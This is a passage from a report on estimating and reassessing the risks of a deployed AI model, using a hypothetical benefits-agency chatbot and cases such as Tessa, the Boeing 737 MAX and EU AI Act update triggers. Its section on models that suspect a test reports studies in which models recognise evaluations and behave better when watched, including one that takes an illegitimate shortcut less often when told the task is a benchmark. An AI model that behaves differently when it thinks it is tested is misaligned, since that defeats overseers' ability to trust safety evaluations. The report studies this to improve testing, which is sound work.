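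OpenAI reported in the same document that its newest model met its standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for an earlier version of GPT-5. It put reliability at over 95% in a separate set of long, difficult conversations. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to go wrong, so multiplying their failure rates by 1.2 million would not give a reliable number of failures. To estimate that number, OpenAI would need the failure rate in a representative sample of long conversations with people in distress, which the October figures don't include.

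How common a problem appears also depends on whether it is counted by message, conversation or user. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages, a third of the figure for users, although the two use slightly different definitions. Similarly, if each reply has a 0.01% chance of a harmful error, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 0.5% chance of at least one, even if the later replies are no worse than the first. Williams and colleagues, who replay only one reply at a time, forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 32.1. It isn't clear that the length of conversations explains the gap, because in early experiments they had found no meaningful benefit from simulating several messages.

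At the benefits agency, suppose 5% of conversations have more than 30 messages, and the assistant makes a harmful error in 1% of these because it loses track of which job the claimant is talking about. That makes 1,000 errors a month, and no number of two-message tests would reveal them. Memory between conversations adds to the problem, because a remark from March can affect an answer in June. The team should therefore test at the lengths that occur in the logs, with extra tests for the longest conversations and for claimants who return several times.

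OpenAI similarly argues that tests of agents that work for long periods should match both the mix and the length of real tasks. After incidents with one such agent, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent language models sometimes behave differently because they have recognised a test. Older software does not do this, although its tests can also be unrepresentative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese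 news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

Models can easily recognise ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This is another reason for the agency to replay real conversations where it can.

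Recognising a test does not necessarily change what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. The strongest sign of an effect comes from experiments that alter what the model believes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the instructions included one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work, tested one artificial task, and calls the result very tentative.

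Researchers can also intervene inside the model by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. Anthropic did this to a Claude model, according to a system card quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, and misbehaviour increased moderately. Suppressing random features had much smaller effects. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in the original tests depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

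*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved the results strongly in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail it even though it would act correctly in real use.

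These results rule out a standard correction, such as multiplying the failure rate by five, because the effect of suspecting a test varies with the model, the task and what the model thinks the test is about. Developers also do not always measure this effect. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader of the system card needs to know whether the model would have acted worse, or only differently, if it had not suspected a test.

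The agency can at least calculate how bad the problem could be. Suppose the assistant's model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 clean runs and never suspects one in real use. If suspicion makes it behave perfectly, only the other 120 runs are evidence about real conversations. The upper bound is 3/120, or 2.5%, which allows 50,000 failures a month instead of 2,000. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or behave the same either way.

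The weight to give the pessimistic figure depends on the hazard. If the search component picks last year's guidance, the model will give the old income limit whether or not the conversation looks like a test. Looking like a test matters more when the model can choose between actions, such as asking a claimant to confirm a change or skipping that step to finish sooner. For hazards that involve such a choice, the team should make the tests as much like real conversations as it can, vary what the model is told about their purpose, and report both results if they differ.

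### What an honest estimate states

A single figure such as "error rate below 0.1%" omits most of what the official who accepts the residual risk needs to know. An honest estimate specifies which conversations it covers, how the team chose the sample, what upper bound the result supports, and how the test is known to differ from real use. The agency's entry for wrong changes to claims might look like this.

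| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant records a change that the claimant did not report |
| Population | About 200,000 conversations a month in which the assistant changes a claim |
| Sample | 3,000 conversations on invented claims, held by volunteers who have claimed benefits |
| Result | No failures found; the grader caught 80 of 100 planted errors |
| 95% upper bound | 0.125% of changes, or 250 a month |
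| Known differences from use | Volunteers were not under stress; no conversation had more than ten messages; the assistant had no memories of earlier ones; the model may have recognised the invented claims as a test |
| Not measured | How many claimants notice a wrong figure before they confirm it |

The bound covers only the uncertainty from sample size and the grader's misses. The team has no good way to add the known differences to the bound as a percentage, so it should list them beside the number and say which way each probably shifts the result. It should also mark the assumptions, such as the forecast of 200,000 changes a month. If claimants use the new function twice as often as forecast, the bound doubles to 500.

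*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends that an organisation record what it knows, what it infers and what remains open before it chooses its tests. It also separates questions an organisation can answer from model outputs from those that require observing people at work. This distinction is useful here because a failure of the assistant causes harm only if nobody corrects it in time. The paper illustrates its process only with a hypothetical hiring system, so it offers no evidence that following the process improves estimates.

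Suppose claimants catch half of the wrong changes on the confirmation screen, and caseworkers catch a fifth of the rest before the next payment. Then 250 wrong changes a month lead to 100 wrong payments. Testing the model cannot measure either fraction. Until the agency has watched real claimants use the confirmation screen, it has no basis for reducing the figure of 250, and the official should decide as if every wrong change will reach somebody's payment.

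## How systems change after they have been reviewed

The upper bound of 250 wrong changes a month applies only to the version of the assistant that the agency tested. The assessed baseline is the exact version and configuration examined in the last assessment. After that assessment, the provider, the agency and the developer of the underlying model can all change the assistant, often for good reasons and without telling each other.

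### Ten ways a system can change

Some changes give a system new abilities, while others expose more people to the abilities it already has. In the table, the owner is the agency staff member responsible for the assessment. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and fine-tuning is extra training on a fairly small set of examples.

| Change | Who makes it | Would the owner hear of it? |
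|---|---|---|
| New model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The model's developer, or the provider when it switches models | If the contract requires notice; the product's name may stay the same |
| System prompt | The provider's engineers, or agency staff with access | Rarely, because it is only an edit to a text |
| Tools | The provider, with the agency's IT department | Usually, because the agency has to grant access to its databases |
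| Memory | The provider | Probably, through the data protection officer |
| Image or voice input | The model's developer builds it, and the provider switches it on | Perhaps from the release notes |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | The agency's own data team | Only if that team knows about the assessment |
| Better prompting or surrounding software | The provider's engineers, or users who share tips | Hardly ever |
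| More computation per answer | The provider, often by changing a setting | Perhaps from a higher bill |
| New group of users | Agency managers, or the users themselves | Rarely, because nothing technical has changed |
| Integration into another product | Another department or company | Only if it needs the agency's permission |

The owner can count on hearing of a change only if making it requires the agency's permission. Changes that don't require permission can do just as much harm. Suppose claimants complain that the assistant asks too many questions, and an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling it to avoid unnecessary ones. The assistant may then stop asking claimants to confirm their monthly earnings, unless separate software enforces that step. The confirmation was the safeguard against recording a lost Saturday shift as a lost job.

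A new group of users can raise the risk even if no one changes the system. If helpline staff start reading the assistant's answers to callers, its mistakes will reach people who phoned because they could not use a chat window and who never see the on-screen reminder to check figures.

### How much ability can rise without retraining

Few companies can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many more can improve a finished one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much five types of technique improve a model: tools, prompting, surrounding software, choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. At the time, little research had systematically compared several such techniques.

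Each technique had its own benchmark, so the compute-equivalent gain provides a common unit for comparing them. It is how many times as much training computation a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it. For example, one small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

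| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
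| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, before wages. A software company could therefore afford to improve such a model even if it couldn't afford to train one.

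Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains apply to one kind of task, whereas extra training tends to help with many. The techniques came from the papers that introduced them, and researchers seldom publish techniques that fail, so the average is probably too high.

Newer studies confirm that a scaffold, the software around a model, can still improve its performance a lot. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, for tasks such as working out what someone believes when another person is deceiving them. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with a scaffold than without one in all 72 runs, by 0.275 points on average, while repeated runs typically varied by only 0.036. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) used three copies of one small model as an agent, a summariser and a corrector. This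 roughly doubled the model's success rate on a benchmark for agents to 8.9%, compared with 7.1% for a model four times its size.

Allowing more work on each task can have a similar effect. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that a programming agent solved more problems when allowed more rounds on each one. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), scaffolds that raised an agent's scores also raised its costs, but an agent that gets further in a task has more work to do, so the extra spending may partly result from the success rather than cause it.

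These studies do not measure gains in Davidson's unit, so they cannot show whether the gains have grown since 2023. The gains may be smaller for the best models, because these already reason step by step and use tools. *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports that scaffolds help stronger models less and can disrupt answers that were already right.

Testing the model alone will not reveal what a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure and still be unable to perform the whole computation by itself. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter for a hazard. Suppose a fraudster tries to make the benefits assistant file false claims automatically. Filing takes five steps, and each succeeds 80% of the time, so a whole claim succeeds in 33% of attempts:

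0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The team therefore rates the hazard as low. Later the provider adds software that detects a failed step and retries it once. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step now succeeds 96% of the time, and a whole claim 82% of the time. The change helps honest claimants finish their forms, as the provider intended. But the low rating depended on the assistant being unreliable, and nobody involved in the change had a reason to revisit the rating.

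Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The agency could similarly treat anything the assistant can nearly do as something it will soon do. These safeguards cost money and may turn out to be unnecessary, so the approach makes most sense for severe harms.

### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

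The chatbot Tessa began as a carefully tested program. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities had an online course that helped prevent eating disorders, but it worked best with human moderators, who were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people. The researchers turned the course into eight scripted conversations, delivered by a chatbot from the company X2AI (later called Cass).

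*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers checked a chatbot called Tessa. They reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The researchers rewrote such replies and found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of comments. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months.

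The most common remaining problem was that Tessa could not answer questions outside its script, so the researchers had it tell users this and return to the lesson. They also warned that someone should keep reading transcripts after the program was finished, because later changes could introduce new faults.

The randomised trial *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by a small margin of about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. Overall eating disorder symptoms improved more in the chatbot group at three months, but not at six. Depression, anxiety and belief in a thin ideal changed no more than in the waiting-list group. The odds of staying free of a clinical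 eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with the chatbot at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six (1.26 to 3.59).

MDedge reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded the development of the chatbot Tessa, agreed to offer it on its website. Cass ran Tessa free of charge. In 2022 Cass added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

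Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

Earlier, in October 2022, NEDA had forwarded screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another charity to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text was scripted, but the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's development, said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody had also changed the script after the researchers worked on it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023 and that Cass corrected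 it. Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close its helpline and promoted the chatbot Tessa as a resource, although it later said these were separate decisions. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot in late May. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The Daily Dot reported that another tester received similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Both were testing the chatbot, so their conversations do not show how many patients received or followed such advice.

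By then the trial was still reasonable evidence about how the eight scripted conversations affected women like its participants, provided that nobody had altered the script. It provided no evidence about the generated answers, because no participant had received any. It also didn't cover people who already had an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues had excluded them during development and referred them to services that included NEDA's helpline, which NEDA was now closing.

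A trial of this size could not rule out rare harm even from the original version. If half of the 700 women used the chatbot and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.9% by the 3/n rule. NEDA could have learned more about the new feature by repeating the transcript review, which would have taken around ten hours a month.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because the original version already used AI to detect the tone of a user's message. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But that AI only helped choose between replies the researchers had written. Once the software could compose its own replies, nobody could read them all in advance.

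### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation reviews changes far more strictly, but it still missed one that contributed to 346 deaths. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and, in some conditions, did not handle as the rules required. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In its original form, MCAS worked only at high speed and under unusual g-forces, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that test pilots then found the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, and that Boeing's managers approved a redesign on 30 March 2016, a year before certification. The redesigned system worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser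 by 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit.

Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware that MCAS had been redesigned. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

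The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe how MCAS now worked at low speeds. Boeing had updated other hazard analyses inconsistently, and had not properly rechecked its design assumptions or identified the extra work that a malfunction could create for pilots.

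One of those assumptions was that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time. A single activation of the original version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees after about two seconds, even if the pilot did nothing. The new version could keep going for more than nine seconds, so a slow response had become much more dangerous. Boeing already knew that one of its own test pilots had taken over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic", but it did not tell the FAA.

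MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, wrong data from this sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw it in test flights. This is compatible with what the Transportation Department's Inspector General found (AIN, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, though they needed the information to judge the risk.

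The reviews all found that Boeing and the FAA largely followed the established process. An FAA draft report found no "noncompliances", but a later Inspector General audit, summarised in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the rules for modified aircraft required Boeing to assess each change and the areas it affected. This worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effect. The sensor affected MCAS, but it fell outside the assessment because it was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it. The Review therefore recommends also examining the "areas affecting a change".

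The benefits agency has a similar weak point in its claims database, where one field accepts only "working" or "not working". The field was harmless while the assistant could only answer questions. It becomes dangerous when the assistant can write to it, even though nobody has changed the database.

Updated analyses might not have prevented the crashes. The international team believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but it was judging with hindsight. In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer had asked about the danger of relying on a single sensor, and the company kept the single-sensor design. Still, an accurate description of the new MCAS would have given the FAA's engineers a reason to ask the same question.

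### Comparing with the wrong version

The people who changed Tessa and MCAS could describe each change as modest. Cass upgraded Tessa's question-and-answer feature, which dealt with the most common problem the researchers had found, but the trial had tested a chatbot that could not write its own advice. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and then extended its range. The early safety analysis, however, described software that could move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees. X could likewise say that it had only added one-click editing to a chatbot that could already generate images.

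The benefits agency adds its new functions all at once, which makes the change hard to overlook. The change could be easier to miss if the provider delivered the functions in monthly updates instead.

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the version reviewed at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers earlier conversations | Claimants repeat themselves less | Stores details of health, income and family |
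| Reads the claimant's record | Answers are more specific | Can reveal an address to anyone who has the password |
| Fills in claim forms | Claimants type less | Makes statements that claimants may not check |
| Submits the forms | Saves one click | Files claims |
| Changes existing claims | Uses the same connection to the database | Can stop a household's payments |

The same thing can happen to an error rate. Suppose the assistant wrongly records 0.1% of changes, or 200 of the 200,000 it makes each month, and each of five later updates raises the rate by 20%. After the first update, a test of 3,000 changes would on average find 3.6 errors instead of 3, a difference that nobody could distinguish from chance. After the fifth, the rate is about 2.5 times the original:

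1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

That makes about 500 wrong changes a month, although each update looked much like the one before. The same test would now find between seven and eight errors on average. Such a result could still be bad luck, but if the team compared it with the three errors expected at the assessed baseline, it would have good reason to run a larger test.

The agency should therefore compare each new version with both the assessed baseline and the previous version. The provider may retire the old model, making it impossible to rerun the original system, so during the assessment the team should save the test conversations, the assistant's replies, the system prompt and a list of everything the assistant can read or change.

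## Deciding when a new assessment is due

Saving the baseline helps only if someone has to compare new versions with it. An update trigger is a change, event or date that obliges someone to reassess. Most laws that require an assessment include such a trigger, but the wording differs so much that the same update can require a complete new assessment under one law and nothing under another.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

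Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

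CERRE tries the definition on a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications.
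- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and the third requires no new code or data. The Act's explanatory text would cover more of them than its definition does. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change counts if it "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition requires an actual effect.

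The definition also refers to "a change", in the singular. An earlier negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a modification or a series of modifications". Without those words, a provider that delivers new functions in five monthly updates can argue that each one, taken alone, is not substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial one.

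The definition of a substantial modification can also miss effects on connected systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one company's program to score patients' surgical risk, and another company's alarm system uses that score to set how closely each patient is monitored. The first company recalibrates its score, as its declared plan allows. The alarm system may then work less well even though nobody has changed it, and neither company has made a substantial modification.

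Planned changes are exempt, which is reasonable if the plan is specific. For systems that keep learning in use, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write their first assessment. A provider could write that the assistant "may gain further tools" and later argue that it had foreseen the connection to the claims database. A regulator could counter this argument with Recital 128, at least for learning systems, because under it the provider is expected to have assessed the planned changes as well as listed them. But the provider of a benefits system checks its own conformity, so no outsider has to read the plan before the change is made.

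The agency's fundamental rights impact assessment has a weaker trigger. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires an assessment for the first use, and the agency must update the information if it "considers" that something has changed. An agency that does not know about a new system prompt will not update the information to reflect it.

Neither trigger fits the benefits assistant at six months. It was probably not high-risk at launch, so it has no conformity assessment to renew. A separate rule requires a first conformity assessment when a new purpose makes a system high-risk. CERRE points out that general-purpose assistants are hard to judge under that rule because no earlier assessment defines what they are for.

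### The compute threshold for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become legally responsible for the result as its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

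The compute threshold is far above what most modifications need. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for better performance typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 1% is 10²³, and the threshold is about 33 times that. Adding tools, memory or a new system prompt requires no training. The European Commission intended this result, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

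The original developer can never cross the threshold. According to Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), everything the developer does to a model after its main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding who is responsible for a model, but it does not show whether a hazard has changed. An agency that waited for the threshold to be crossed before updating its assessment would probably never update it.

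### Model Reports under the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has much better wording. A developer that signs it writes a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". Examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new uses, integration into other systems, and serious incidents or near misses, even with a similar model. Better test methods also count, so a report can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

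The Code sets several deadlines:

- If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.
- It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more if it provides an interim report.
- For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, even if nothing has triggered one.

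The developer can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The last exception requires the developer to find no materially different risk scenario and no meaningfully higher scores on relevant benchmarks, allowing a margin for measurement error. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A developer therefore cannot compare each model only with the one before it, but a model released before the Code can serve as the reference even if nobody fully assessed it.

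The main weakness is that the developer decides what is "material". The Code also covers only large-scale risks, so a change that stops thousands of benefit payments might not count.

### Four other laws

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks every year, and also before they deploy functions likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks they have identified. A platform that overlooked a risk in its last assessment can easily conclude that a new feature has no critical impact on that risk. The European Commission is examining whether X should have done an assessment before deploying Grok.

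The UK's Online Safety Act has a lower threshold. A service must carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to any aspect of its design or operation, but this assessment only has to cover the effects of the proposed change.

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk from the use of personal data changes. This covers giving a system new memory or sharing data with new recipients, whatever the technology. But the organisation has to notice that the risk has changed before it knows that a review is due.

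California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report, with a summary of their risk assessments, when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The public can compare this explanation with what the developer does, but the developer can set a high threshold so that fewer modifications require a new report.

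| Trigger | Changes it catches | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | New tools, inputs or purpose in a high-risk system | Planned changes, series of small updates, effects on connected systems |
| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | New users or a new role in the agency's work | Prompts, settings and model versions that the agency never hears about |
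| Compute threshold | Very extensive retraining by another company | Prompts, tools, memory, better software and nearly all fine-tuning |
| Code of Practice | New weights, tools, inputs, computation per answer and integrations | Harms too small to count as systemic |
| Digital Services Act | Major new features on the largest platforms | Gradual changes, until the yearly assessment |
| Online Safety Act | Changes to the design or operation of services within the law | New behaviour by users when the service itself stays the same |
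| GDPR | Memory, new kinds of personal data, new recipients | Wrong general guidance that involves no personal data |
| SB 53 | New or heavily modified frontier models | Tools, memory and users that a customer adds |

The benefits agency could comply with every law that applies to it and still not reassess its system after improving a prompt or adding a retry function, so it needs its own trigger for new assessments.

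### Screening every change at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants change all the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot approve every new pump. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator decides whether a change needs approval by checking it against fixed criteria. By the usual procedure, staff first screen the change to see whether it could affect anything that matters in the plant's safety analysis report. If it could, they evaluate it in writing. The operator must ask the NRC for a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

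- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood of a malfunction, that the report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the report uses.

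The rule counts these as eight criteria, because each of the first three covers two cases. The last criterion, which is easy to overlook, stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. The benefits agency could make the same mistake by replacing its test questions or its grader in the same month as it replaces the model.

Before 1999, a change needed approval if it might increase a risk at all, which was hard to apply to trivial changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance NEI 96-07 now puts a number on "minimal" for radiation doses. Roughly, a change may use up to 10% of the gap between the dose the plant currently calculates for an accident and the regulatory limit, provided the dose also stays below a stricter guideline value. Five such changes would leave 59% of the original gap:

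0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Each change gets a smaller allowance than the one before, so the plant can approach the limit but not pass it. However, the operator compares each change with the updated safety report, which already includes the earlier changes. The rule itself does not require anyone to consider whether the total loss of 41% of the gap is acceptable.

Self-screening can also go wrong. Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without asking the NRC to approve the new design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the agency's own inspectors had missed chances to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation. Screening works only if the answers on the form are right, so someone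 other than the person proposing the change has to check them.

### Approving changes in advance

The manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes it can predict together with the device. According to the FDA's guidance for devices with AI, the manufacturer describes the specific changes in the plan, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other.

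For example, a manufacturer of software that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify where the images come from, which test set the engineers must keep separate, and how many strokes the new version must find. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

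The AI Act's exemption for planned changes resembles the FDA's approach, but the FDA reads and approves the plan before anyone relies on it. Planning changes in advance takes work at the start, and it suits repeated changes with measurable results better than new abilities. For example, nobody could have written a meaningful test of the assistant's ability to change claims before deciding how that function would work.

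The benefits agency could use such a plan for the yearly change in income limits. The plan would name the pages that change and require 1,000 test questions about the new limits, some of them in claimants' own words. If the assistant made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. If the test found an error, the assistant would stop answering questions about limits and refer claimants to a caseworker until engineers had fixed the cause. The agency could approve this plan once and use it every year.

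### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Frontier model developers also set their own thresholds in their published safety frameworks. Early frameworks mostly relied on effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as additional computation.

| Developer | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough in methods (2023) | Significant changes in how it deploys a model, or updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability (2025) |
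| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (2024) | A risk report every three to six months (2026) |

Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a judgement about what is "meaningful". But a threshold based mainly on training misses the gains from tools and better software. A developer that waits for a fourfold increase may also overlook a dangerous ability that appears after a threefold one. OpenAI's later wording is the most useful for a deployer, because it covers new features and access as well as new models.

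Anthropic's 2024 policy had another good feature. It measured the increase from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Five successive increases of a third each would therefore have crossed the fourfold threshold:

1.33⁵ ≈ 4.2

If Anthropic had compared each model only with the one before, none of the five would have come close.

### A trigger scheme for the benefits assistant

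The agency can combine the nuclear rule's short form for every change, the FDA's plan for routine changes, and the Code of Practice's fixed date. It should always compare the current system with the assessed baseline. Whoever proposes a change fills in the form, and the owner of the assessment checks the answers, counting "don't know" as "yes".

The table shows the form with the answers for the update that adds memory and lets the assistant file and change claims.

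| Compared with the assessed baseline: | Answer for the update |
|---|---|
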